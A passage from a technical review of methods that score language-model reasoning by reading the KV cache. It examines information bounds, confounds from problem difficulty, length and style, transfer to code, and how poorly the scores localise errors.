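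With 4,096 directions and a vocabulary of 150,000, this is about 378 tokens of text for each position in the cache.

The calculation is correct, but it counts states that no text can produce. Because of the causal mask, each entry depends only on the tokens up to its position. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) also proves this, and *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) writes each entry as a function of those tokens. For fixed weights, texts of L tokens can therefore produce at most V^L different caches, and the text is enough to identify each one.

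The same reasoning applies to information about whether the answer is right. Let x be the full text including the question, H the cache and Y the correctness of the answer. Since H is a function of x,

I(H; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

where I is the mutual information. Kuang and colleagues argue for the opposite inequality, because the model chooses each token based on the cache. If both hold, the two amounts are equal. They say that the amounts generally differ because many residual vectors lead to the same next token. But that only shows that a single token doesn't determine the vector behind it. The whole text does.

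The cache can contain information that isn't in the text when something besides the text has shaped it, as in latent reasoning or the injection experiments. Otherwise, its advantage is that the model has already done the computation. The product 347 × 58 is determined by its factors, but a reader who can't multiply still benefits from seeing 20,126. Similarly, the model can use a single extra token to read a result from the cache that a small text reader would have to work out. A text reader as large as the original model can redo the work, which is consistent with the nearly equal scores.

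### Difficulty, length and style

A scorer can predict correctness without detecting mistakes if it gives high scores to solutions of easy problems, which are usually correct. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies predicting success from internal states don't control for difficulty, although difficulty can be decoded from those states. KV-CoE's results have this weakness because the AUROC compares solutions to different problems.

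Xing and colleagues trained a small network to estimate difficulty from the prompt's cache, before the model had written anything, and used the estimate to choose between a short answer and long reasoning. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 60.4% on MATH-500 using an average of 3,963 tokens. It scored 61.0% with 4,150 tokens when it always reasoned and 56.8% with 616 when it never did. Choosing at random for the same average length would give about 60.8%, so the estimate didn't help in this test.

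This objection applies less to One-Token Verification and KV-PRM. When a scorer chooses among solutions to the same problem, the difficulty is the same for all of them, so it can't explain the two methods' gains over random choice and majority voting.

That source could still be length or style. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question. A probe on the internal states picked the right answer in 71% of 237 pairs, but a program that only weighted the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 76%. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten surface features, including length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning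 Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a simple length rule in all 20 runs of one evaluation.

These studies used residual vectors, but keys and values are projections of those vectors and can carry the same cues. None of the main comparisons for the three cache methods includes a scorer that uses only length or word counts.

Zhuang and colleagues' training target builds in a preference for short solutions. Suppose a solution has an 80% chance of being right after 1,000 tokens. The best prediction of the target is 0.65 if the solution will end at 2,000 tokens, but 0.575 if it will end at 4,000. When the target was 1 or 0 throughout, voting accuracy for Qwen3-4B was 81.4% and 68.5%, still above the majority vote. The preference therefore explains little of the gain, although the scorer could have learned other cues from length.

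They also edited a solution to a simple problem about fabric. Some edits shortened it or changed its format but preserved the logic, while others introduced wrong numbers or a faulty last step. They say the score rose for correct versions and fell for faulty ones, but give no figures.

Testing the scorers on new tasks is another check, because cues specific to math solutions should be less useful there. Zhuang and colleagues tested only math, but Kuang and colleagues used their math-trained scorers on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Accuracy rose from 71.3% for one attempt to 80.5% with the cache reader and tree search, compared with 79.3% for the text reader. The text reader was ahead by one problem in each of the other three comparisons. The scorers learned something that isn't limited to math, but reading the cache gave no clear advantage in transferring it to code.

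### From a score to a computation

Even an accurate score doesn't identify an intermediate result. A score of 0.3 could mean that the model has dropped a quantity, used the wrong method or been given a problem it rarely solves. By contrast, decoding could show that a model answering a question with filler tokens had retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

The scores also locate mistakes poorly. KV-CoE averages over the whole solution. One-Token Verification produces a score after every token, but its target falls in the same way whether a solution goes wrong in its last line or at the start. KV-PRM has separate targets for each stage, so a drop between the planner and the solver would suggest where the mistake occurred. But a stage can contain many calculations, and the scores are imprecise. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, the scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual share of successful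 continuations. On AIME 2024, the average score was 0.41, while the actual share was 0.18.

None of the three groups patched known intermediate results to find out which entries determine the score. In one experiment, however, Kuang and colleagues adjusted every cache entry after each stage in the direction that raised the score, and the next stage continued from the altered cache. Accuracy on MATH rose from 60.2% to 61.8% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 60.8% to 62.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. This suggests that the score responds to something the model uses, but the experiment had no control with random changes of the same size, and it doesn't show what the adjustment changed.
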